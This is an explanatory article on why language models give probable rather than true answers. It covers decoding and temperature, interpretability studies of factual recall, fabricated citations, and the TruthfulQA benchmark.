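# How language models distinguish likely answers from true answers

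## What is the difference between a likely answer and a true one?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to come next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build their replies by making that estimate over and over. People mostly use them to get true, or at least good, answers to questions such as what the capital of a country is, what to take for a headache or which watch to buy, but the model computes how probable the text of an answer is. A probable answer is often true, since most of what people write about capital cities is correct, but it can also be false.

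*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the target of training as the relative frequency of each passage among everything written in a language. A high probability then means that a passage is typical. Nothing in the training objective refers to the world, so a false sentence that people often write can get a higher probability than a true one that they rarely write.

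### From a question to an answer

Before the model sees a question, software cuts it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. They come from a fixed vocabulary, which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts at 50,000 to 200,000 entries for a typical model. The model condenses the tokens so far into one list of a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, fixed during training. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, or logit. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

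probability of token v = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The calculation produces a probability for every token, and choosing a token is a separate step. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose the vocabulary splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". If "Can" has probability 0.82 and "berra" has probability 0.98 after "Can", then "Canberra" has probability of about 0.80. The number of possible sequences grows very fast with length. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) counts about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000, so nobody can list them all with their probabilities.

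"Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are different strings that give the same answer. Someone who wants a fact cares little about the wording, so the useful quantity is the answer distribution, which is the probability a model gives to each answer to a question, with different wordings of the same answer added together. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the question repeatedly. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the share of replies that give each distinct answer. The estimate is rough when there are few replies. With twenty replies, an answer whose real probability is 0.80 will commonly have a share between 0.7 and 0.9, and an answer with probability 0.03 will not appear at all a little more than half the time.

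Many current models also write intermediate text, called thinking, before the final answer. The user then cares about the distribution over final answers, regardless of the thinking that led to them.

### How a system picks one answer

The simplest rule for choosing tokens is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 may have the longest piece, but the dart will still land elsewhere more than half the time.

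Temperature (T) adjusts the token probabilities before the system samples from them. The system divides every score by T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, values above 1 even the probabilities out, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. The ranking of the tokens never changes. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, only how readily the system picks less likely tokens.

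Most systems also exclude the least likely tokens. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, so a sampler is practically certain to pick at least one over 500 tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, guards against this by sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95.

The best decoding rule depends on the task. Greedy decoding tends to make long prose flat and repetitive, and when a story has several reasonable continuations, sampling among them reflects the language better. But when a question has one right answer and the model's most probable answer is true, sampling any other answer is a mistake. However, greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable *answer*. Suppose a true answer has three common wordings, each starting with a different token and each with probability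 0.2, while a false answer has one wording with probability 0.4. The true answer has a total probability of 0.6, but greedy decoding produces the false one.

In practice, users mostly get samples. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1.0 by default for developers who call their models, that DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web interface, and that several frontier models now reject any setting but the default. Even at temperature zero, replies can differ. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the remaining variation mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The resulting tiny difference in a score can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

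### Base models and post-training

A base model is trained only to predict text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Barolo explains that it treats an instruction as more text to complete, so it may continue a list of quiz questions with another question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base model and a finished assistant the same prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. The assistant answers, while the base model continues the text as a web page might.

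Post-training moves a model from likely answers towards true ones. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example replies, still by predicting tokens. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or other models compare replies, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model for correct results on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

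Nothing in the base model's training refers to the world, but these later stages can make training depend on truth. Checking mathematics answers does this, at least for the sort of question a program can check. Preference tuning does it only as far as the judges can recognise a true answer. In the standard version that Aboulalaâ sets out, the ideal result multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The judges' approval can therefore lift a true answer above a false one that was more probable, but it raises the probability of false answers in the same way.

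### Four kinds of question

Whether a likely answer is also a good one depends a great deal on the question.

A settled question is a clear question with one right answer that can be checked, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the active ingredient in Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. Any other answer to a settled question is an error. Saying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, is unhelpful but not false.

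"Name a moon of Jupiter" is a multi-answer question, meaning a clear question with several right answers, any one of which will do. An answer is an error only if it falls outside the right set. A model that answers Europa one day and Io the next has made no error, but if it gave two different answers for the capital of Australia, at least one would be wrong. Multi-answer questions are common in professional work. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who could properly order either a blood count or a urine test, and argues that current reinforcement learning suits these cases badly because it rewards a model for settling on the single most likely correct answer.

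Some questions leave out information needed to answer them properly. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives the example "what's the capital?", with no country named. A good reply asks which country is meant or says which one it is assuming. Assuming a country without saying so is an error, even if the reply correctly names that country's capital. Answers to such questions can also be hard to mark. The question in the paper's title comes from a widely used test set whose official answer is Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is the second tier of English football, where Leicester has played in recent years and Manchester City has not, so the answer marked wrong rests on what is arguably the better reading.

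Underspecified questions are common in the tests used to judge models. Huang and colleagues used a model to sort questions from four popular test sets, and it labelled between 16% and 53% of them underspecified. Those shares are approximate, since the model agreed with expert labels only 77% of the time. When a model rewrote the unclear questions to supply the missing details, GPT-4o's score on one set rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. That gain is an upper limit because the rewriting model could see the official answers, but unclear wording must still account for a fair part of what looks like ignorance in older test results. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of financial queries, cites earlier findings that models rarely resolve an ambiguity unless prompted to.

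The last kind is the judgement question, whose best answer depends on the asker's aims or on a dispute that evidence has not settled. An example is "Which smartwatch should I buy?" Huang and colleagues classify a request for the best smartwatches as underspecified because it leaves the standard of "best" open, and they have a point. But supplying the missing information may not settle a judgement question. "What's the capital?" has a settled answer once the asker names the country, whereas two sensible advisers who know the buyer's budget and purpose may still recommend different watches. Their disagreement is not itself an error, though either adviser could make one by recommending a model that does not exist, giving the wrong battery life, ignoring something the buyer said, or presenting a contested opinion as fact.

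Real questions do not always fit neatly into one category. Wang and colleagues treat "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" as a multi-answer question, with acetaminophen and ibuprofen equally valid. The two are not equally valid for someone with a stomach ulcer, so a careful pharmacist would ask about that before recommending one.

### Canberra and the moons of Jupiter

The meaning of a probability depends on the kind of question. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.17 and Melbourne 0.03. Asked to name a moon of Jupiter, it gives Europa 0.45, Io 0.25, Ganymede 0.20, Callisto 0.07 and Titan 0.03. Titan is a moon of Saturn, but the other four answers are correct.

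A model's chance of answering correctly is the total correct probability, the sum of the probabilities it gives to all the right answers. For Australia's capital this is 0.80, and for Jupiter's moon it is 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.97. Over a hundred samples, the model would get the capital wrong about twenty times and the moon about three times. Yet the top answer alone, at 0.80 against 0.45, makes the model look much more certain about the capital. Its answers would also look more consistent there, since two samples agree about 67% of the time on the capital and only 31% of the time on the moon. This is a problem for any measure of confidence that relies on agreement.

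Changing the temperature moves all these figures. If each name is a single token, the results are:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Europa | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Any true moon of Jupiter | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes rare wrong answers but keeps common ones. On the Jupiter question, the four true moons together reach the threshold, so Titan drops out and the model is always right. On the Australia question, Canberra alone falls short of the threshold, so Sydney stays in and the error rate falls only from 20% to about 18%. Greedy decoding would get both questions right every time, but only because a true answer is the most probable one in each case. If Sydney had a probability of 0.55 and Canberra 0.45, greedy decoding would always produce Sydney.

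### Two pictures of what the model is doing

The example doesn't show where the 0.80 comes from. One explanation is that the model looks the fact up. On this view, training has stored a link between Australia, the idea of a capital and Canberra in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The question activates that link, much as a query retrieves a record from a database. The 0.17 for Sydney is then interference, either from a weak link or from a stronger one between Australia and its best-known city. This would explain how a model can give the same fact in response to wordings that weren't in its training text. If it is right, mistakes should occur mainly when a fact was rare in that text or when the question fails to activate the link.

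On the rival view, the model imitates human answers. It has learned how people reply to such questions, and it gives the reply that a suitable writer would probably give. The 0.17 is then roughly the weight the model gives to people who think the capital is Sydney. The model could still answer more accurately than most of the people it learned from, because it could draw on many writers and favour encyclopedias over casual chat, especially after post-training that rewards accuracy. If this view is right, the model's mistakes should be concentrated where people's mistakes are, including on subjects that people write about constantly.

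Under both accounts, a model asked for the capital of Australia would answer Canberra most of the time and Sydney some of the time. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to ask questions where the stored fact and the popular answer differ, or examine the network while it answers.

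## Does a model look up facts or predict plausible text?

Researchers examining networks as they complete factual sentences have found a process that looks much like a lookup, but they have also found networks reaching the right answer without one. The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a competent model completes with "German", can illustrate both.

### One prompt, layer by layer

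The calculation that turns tokens into scores runs through a stack of layers. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 of them. Throughout the stack the network keeps one list of numbers, or vector, for each token in the prompt. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a list learned in training that is the same wherever the token appears, and every layer adds two things to it:

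new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, using only that position's vector and its own parameters, so anything it adds that wasn't already in the prompt must come from training. Only the vector at the last position, here the one for "is", determines the next token.

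The information "German" therefore has to get into the vector for "is", and on the standard account this happens in three stages. Suppose "Angela" and "Merkel" are each a single token. Neither token alone identifies the former chancellor, so attention in the early layers first copies information about "Angela" to the position of "Merkel", whose vector comes to represent the person. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add her attributes to that vector, such as her country, profession and language. Finally, once the vector for "is" encodes which attribute the prompt is about, attention at that position extracts that attribute from the vector for "Merkel".

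The middle stage resembles a lookup. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealised version with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". One matrix in the MLP responds strongly when the vector contains both "Michael" and "Jordan". An activation function suppresses weak, accidental responses. Another matrix then adds whatever training has linked to that person, such as playing basketball or belonging to the Chicago Bulls. The parameters store these links whether or not anyone has mentioned Jordan. The links may be false, and the network retrieves false ones by the same steps as true ones.

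### The evidence for the three stages

The account goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which used a method called causal tracing, mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers ran the model repeatedly on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. They then kept the noise but restored a single vector, at one position and one layer, to its value in the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector contains information the answer depends on.

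On average, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring only the MLPs' contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The effect in the middle layers at the end of the name was a new finding, whereas a strong effect at the end of the prompt would be expected because the network produces its answer there.

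Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of a subject and output stored properties of it. They tested this by editing a stored property with a small, calculated change to the weights of a single MLP. One such edit made the model place the Space Needle in Paris, and on a standard editing test their method produced the intended new answer 99.8% of the time.

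In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how the fact then gets from the subject's name to the answer. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for the larger GPT-J, and blocked the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The last position evidently receives information about what is being asked before it receives the answer.

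They also converted the vector at the end of the subject's name into token scores, as if it were the network's final output. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the fifty highest-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, and switching off the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%. The answer itself had an average rank of about 1,000, and attention usually raised it to first place. So the vector for the name holds a lot of loosely related material, and attention selects from it.

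Geva and colleagues observed attention making this selection in 68% of GPT-2's prompts, so this account doesn't fully describe what happened in nearly a third of them. They also found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, stored links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, so the MLPs were not the only place where the model stored this information.

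Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits to a fact often work best in layers other than the ones causal tracing identifies. This raises further doubt about whether causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, since that ought to be the best place to change it.

### Scattered layers and backup routes

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation for the mismatch. The researchers looked for the smallest set of layers that the name has to pass through before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, each on 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

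The researchers first looked for the layer where the model finishes its essential processing of the name. They froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" at a given layer and fed the frozen copy to every later layer. If the model still answered "German", no essential processing of those vectors remained after that layer. The earliest layer where this worked was the endpoint.

Then they tried to skip layers before that point, using a second prompt of the same form, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". At each layer they wanted to skip, they replaced the activity at the name's position with the activity from the Gates prompt, and they carried Merkel's vector over the gap to the next layer on the candidate route. If the answer stays "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary, and if it changes to "English", the jump was too long. Starting from the embedding,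 their search repeatedly takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In their Merkel example, a jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails, a jump to layer 4 works, and the next jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8.

To look for backup routes, they repeated the search without the early end point, so that it could use layers through the last one.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average end of the main route | layer 4.6 | layer 8.0 |
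| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, backup route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of the backup route | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |

"Scattered" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, since two thirds of LLaMA's main routes skip no layers. In both models, a fact rarely depends on a single layer. The average main route has about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and the search is designed so that a longer jump cannot shorten any of these routes.

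The finished vector also doesn't always contain everything the answer needs. Hochman and colleagues took the vector from the end of the main route, supplied it to all the later layers, and filled the earlier ones with activity from the Gates prompt. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. On many routes, attention had sent necessary information from the name to later positions before the route was complete. This makes it hard to say when the network has "retrieved" the fact. It may also explain why editing and tracing disagree, since an edit can succeed at any step the computation needs, wherever the information is stored.

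The first of the three stages also looks less distinct than the standard account implies. A method for reading names out of vectors recovered the full name of the person or thing along only 12.9% of LLaMA's main routes and 9.1% of Qwen's. The method may miss identities that the network holds in another form, but the network can apparently produce "German" without a readable "this is Angela Merkel".

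The network gives the right answer when an experimenter forces it to use the backup routes. In about a third of prompts, joining the beginning of a main route to the end of a backup route also worked. It is unknown whether the network uses backup or combined routes in an ordinary run, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper routes may be leftovers from training. The measured depth of the backup routes also depends partly on the method. When frozen copies of Merkel's vector replaced the activity from the Gates prompt, LLaMA's backup routes ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, though their length hardly changed.

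### Facts as geometry

Most of this work assumes that MLP weights store the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative in which the vector for a subject already contains the facts and the MLP only chooses among them.

Imagine that every subject has one answer for each of R relations, such as mother tongue, birthplace and profession. In their construction, a subject's embedding is a combination of its attributes:

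vector for Merkel = vector for her mother tongue + vector for her birthplace + vector for her profession + ...

Each attribute has its own block of the subject's embedding. When the prompt names a relation, the MLP lets the matching block through and suppresses the others. A one-layer network can provably store every fact about N subjects and R relations this way, using embeddings of length 6R log N + 1. If the number of relations is fixed, squaring the number of subjects only about doubles the length of the embeddings. In the older theory, where embeddings are random and unrelated to one another, the number of weights in the attention or MLP layers has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

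Every subject needs its own embedding, so the total number of parameters is similar. The facts are stored in those embeddings instead of in the part of the network that computes.

An MLP that only selects attributes should also work on facts it wasn't trained on. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by training small networks on one set of facts, freezing the MLP, and giving the subjects new embeddings built from a different set. The frozen MLP picked out the right attributes without retraining. It should have failed if it had stored the old facts itself.

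The theory gives a reason why writing out intermediate steps helps with chained questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer in one pass, the network needs either an MLP whose width grows with the number of facts or embeddings that grow exponentially with the number of steps. A single layer is enough if the network writes out each intermediate answer.

The proofs and main experiments cover single-layer networks and synthetic facts, which pair single-token subjects with attributes at random, one to one. Real names often span several tokens, so in a large model any such structure would have to form in the middle layers, after the network has combined the name's tokens. This is compatible with the attribute-rich vectors that Geva and colleagues observed, but the tests on pretrained language models are still preliminary.

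How far any of these mechanisms deserves the word "lookup" is partly a matter of description. Beckmann points out that one matrix multiplication has two equally valid readings. One can say that each output combines many inputs, which sounds like computing, or that each input releases a stored row of associations, which sounds like retrieving. The numbers are the same. Beckmann suggests a way to give the distinction some empirical content, by measuring how much of the weight behind an output comes from its single largest input:

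connectivity ratio = largest input weight / sum of all input weights (ignoring signs)

A ratio near 1 would suggest retrieval, and a ratio near 0 would suggest combination. This is a proposal for future work, and real networks may have no clean boundary between the two.

### Four ways to complete a factual sentence

In the experiments on Merkel and the Space Needle, the researchers picked prompts that the models completed correctly and assumed the models had recalled the answers. This is a weakness because most people would guess "German" for anyone called Angela Merkel, and "English" is a fair guess for anyone called Bill Gates.

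Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, illustrate the problem with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" may have stored the children's author's birthplace, or it may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. The paper distinguishes four ways a model can continue such a prompt and uses a method called PrISM to build sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, an earlier series from Meta.

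| Way of completing | Example from GPT-2 XL | Where causal tracing found the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | MLPs in the middle layers, at the end of the name |
| Shallow cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | No decisive position |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (the right answer is Berlin) | Late layers, at the end of the prompt |
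| Generic text | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" → "book" | Late layers, at the end of the prompt |

They sorted the cases by whether the model was completing a fact, whether its answer was stable, and whether a cue could explain it. For generic text, they used ordinary Wikipedia sentences cut off before a word that was neither a name nor a number. For the factual prompts, they worded each question several ways, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as guesswork if it appeared for only one.

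There were three kinds of cue. The answer might overlap with the name, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The name might suggest a place, which the researchers checked by asking the model where that name is common. Or the wording of the prompt might favour an answer regardless of the subject. For example, GPT-2 XL said the invented Balo Windhair was a citizen of Canada, apparently because of the phrase "has a citizenship of". For the shallow-cue set, they used only invented names, so the model could not have stored any facts about them. For exact recall, they required a correct, confident answer with no detectable cue, about a subject with enough Wikipedia page views for the model to have plausibly learned the fact.

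When the four cases were tested separately, only exact recall showed the pattern from 2022, with its clear peak in the MLPs at the end of the subject's name. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork, and 7% for generic text. With shallow cues there was little or no drop, and MLPs at the end of the prompt seemed to supply the answer. A small classifier given only the tracing results identified which of the four was at work 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

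The finding that most challenged the earlier research came when Saynova and colleagues reran causal tracing on a roughly equal mix of exact recall, shallow cues and guesswork. The average showed the classic peak, even though two thirds of the examples did not show it on their own. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the model was recalling facts throughout.

This could easily have happened. Geva's and Hochman's experiments also used prompts from CounterFact, the collection that Meng and colleagues created. Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510, or 42%, as possibly resting on a cue. The possible cue was the wording in 335 of them, a person's name in 155, and both in 20. One flagged prompt is "MacApp, a product created by", where "Apple" is a likely continuation whatever the product. About 478 prompts, or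 40%, look like exact recall. Most of the rest concern subjects so obscure that the model probably never stored the fact.

A flag shows that a cue was available, not that the model relied on it. GPT-2 XL may well have stored the maker of MacApp too. But the filters missed some cues, and they could not detect guesswork in CounterFact because it has only one wording for each fact. The 42% is best treated as a rough estimate of how much of the test set cannot distinguish recall from a shortcut.

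The separation of the four cases has weaknesses. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL covers only 191 distinct facts. Every subject in the shallow-cue set is invented, so its results might reflect the unfamiliar names as much as the use of a cue. The tracing results also changed somewhat depending on whether the examples had high or low probabilities, so part of the contrast may be between strong and weak predictions. Still, the basic criticism holds, and it also applies to the newer work. Hochman and colleagues chose their prompts by whether the model answered correctly, so some of the short routes that end by layer 5 may lead to a guess based on the name.

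### Recall as a kind of prediction

Looking up facts and predicting plausible text are compatible, because prediction is the task and recall is one way of doing it. A model that has to continue an encyclopedia article about Merkel does better if it has stored her mother tongue, but if it hasn't, it can guess the language from the sound of her name. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training objective reveals little about how a model predicts the next token, and that stored facts and crude shortcuts coexist in the same model.

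They can probably also contribute to the same answer. Because every layer adds its output to a running total, a stored link, a name and a familiar phrase can all raise the score of "German" at once. The 0.80 for Canberra could likewise come from a mix of recall and habit.

This evidence comes from experiments in which models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026 completed short sentences with a single word. It shows that recall and shortcuts both exist, but it is harder to say how the balance between them has shifted in the largest models.

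### What happens when a lookup fails

A language model differs most clearly from a database when the fact is missing. A database query for a missing record returns nothing, but softmax always makes some token the most probable, so the system can keep choosing tokens until it has a fluent answer. A model can produce "I don't know", but those words have to become more probable than a guess, which depends on post-training and partly on internal signals of whether a name is familiar.

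In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models and model variants for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with over a million publications and some with fewer than fifty. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested, and a model refused a topic only once. The prompt forbade commentary, which discouraged models from admitting ignorance, so the low number of refusals shows what a network does when it has to supply references more than how an assistant would behave in conversation.

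When small models had no reference to recall, they produced text that looked like one. Llama 3.2 1B supplied 215 references, and the checking system could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. One would expect common surnames and plausible titles from a system that has learned how citations look.

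References can also be partly wrong. For Llama 3.1 405B, 72% of references were fully correct and 13% could not be verified, while for the 8B version the figures were 30% and 42%. Many of the rest cited real papers but gave the wrong author, year or journal. A damaged database can contain such errors, but a sound one does not generate a new year for a paper when the original is missing.

Smith and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how networks pack facts together. A network stores far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap. Reading out one concept then also picks up a little of the others:

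readout = signal from the wanted concept + interference from all the others

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 1/64. One such overlap is negligible, but many together can drown out a weak signal. Frequent mentions in training strengthen the signal, and a larger network has more room and so less interference. On this account, when a lookup fails, only the interference remains, and the network turns it into text as it would any other signal. Measurements across 16 models of known size fit this account but don't prove it. Model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Even the best model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored only 0.43 out of 1 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

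A network also differs from a database in how it retrieves facts. A database can give each person an identifier, so that every alias leads to the same record. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares questions that use different names for the same thing. Accuracy rises with how often the name in the question occurs, and also with how often the thing is mentioned under all its names. Evidently, some but not all of what a network learns under one name is available under another, which is one reason a model can have a fact stored and still fail to produce it.

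## When does imitating human answers produce the truth?

A network can only recall what it learned in training, so the truth of its answers depends on what people wrote and on how training combined conflicting accounts. Evans (2024) suggests in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* that a model answering without thinking first acts roughly as if it were taking a weighted vote among the human texts relevant to the question.

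### A weighted vote

Evans presented this as a conjecture about the models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem. GPT-3.5 could immediately answer, in one word, that the theorem is not false, but it had surely not gone through the proof first. Most people who can state the theorem haven't gone through the proof either. On Evans's account, the model gives the answer that reliable texts give.

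In the simplest version, which Evans credits to a suggestion by Andrew Trask, the model has memorised its training documents. Each passage votes for the answer it contains, and passages that closely resemble the question count for more. Post-training adds a second weight. If judges reward true answers, training favours the kinds of source that tended to supply them, so an encyclopedia article may come to outweigh a forum post. As a formula:

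share of an answer = total weight of the passages that give it / total weight of all relevant passages

A vote like this can be more accurate than most of the voters, which is why averaging many people's forecasts often works. The vote fails when most voters make the same mistake.

Evans gives several reasons to think this picture is incomplete. Models can answer elementary arithmetic questions that appear in no document, so there are no votes to count. To say whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell, a model may have to find both birth dates and compare them inside the network, which GPT-4 did poorly when the dates were close. A model might also judge an answer by something like an expert's intuition. Or it might have combined related facts during training, although Evans doubts that this happens much for complex scientific questions. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering,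 those steps can also determine the answer.

The vote explanation also risks circularity, because something has to decide which passages are relevant. If that takes a full language model, the vote explains very little, so Evans suggests imagining a much simpler model in that role. The experiments on recall also found links between names and attributes inside networks, with no collection of passages to poll. The vote is best understood as a description of what training tends to produce.

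### The vote in numbers

Suppose that 40% of the relevant passages give the right answer, 60% give a wrong one, and each answer is a single token. Whether imitating these passages produces the right answer depends on how much the wrong ones agree with one another.

| Wrong passages | Weight of right passages | Truth when sampling at T = 1 | Truth when sampling at T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
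| All share one error | 1 | 40% | 31% | Always wrong |
| Spread evenly over six errors | 1 | 40% | 73% | Always right |
| All share one error | 3 | 67% | 80% | Always right |

If 40% of human answers are true and the rest are split evenly among six different errors, each error accounts for only 10%, so the truth is the most common answer. A model that matches these proportions and samples at temperature 1 still gives one of the errors 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature favors the most common answer, which helps when that answer is true and does harm when it is a shared error.

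In the last row, the right passages come from sources that count three times as much. The truth then has 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 out of a total of 1.8, or 67%, which puts it ahead even if all the wrong passages share the same error. Any weight above 1.5 would be enough. If only 10% of the passages were right, their sources would need more than nine times the weight of the others. Weighting also depends on being able to recognise reliable sources, and an error that textbooks repeat gets the textbooks' weight.

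Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a controlled experiment close to the first two rows. Krestnikov trained networks from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In others, they all applied the same false rule. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct and wrong solutions equal probability in both cases.

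With 86 million parameters, the networks gave the correct solution 59% of the probability when the errors in their training data were random and 49% when the errors followed the false rule. With greedy decoding, the networks trained on random errors solved 53% of new problems correctly, compared with 36% for those trained on the false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the training solutions, as in the invented example, the network gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 90% of comparisons when the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions.

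The nine points above an even split are more than counting votes would predict. Krestnikov suspected that unpredictable errors lose to the truth because they are harder to compress, but two experiments failed to show this, and networks below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth on the main training set. One consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, also lost to the truth. The basic contrast between unpredictable and consistent errors persisted in networks of up to three billion parameters. These models are small and were trained on artificial text, but the results show that training a model to predict text does not by itself remove a consistent falsehood.

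### Imitative falsehoods

An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test for such answers, contrasts them with ordinary failures of learning. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643. People don't commonly write GPT-3's wrong answer, and a model that learned its training text better would make fewer mistakes of this kind. But that model could be more likely to repeat a popular superstition.

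The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model. Because they selected many of the questions to make GPT-3 fail, its score is a poor measure of how often it was wrong in ordinary use.

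An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. The researchers therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access, asked to spend about two minutes on each question, scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

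Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A small model could score well by giving uninformative answers like this, but that doesn't fully explain the results, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that used the same true and false answers for every model.

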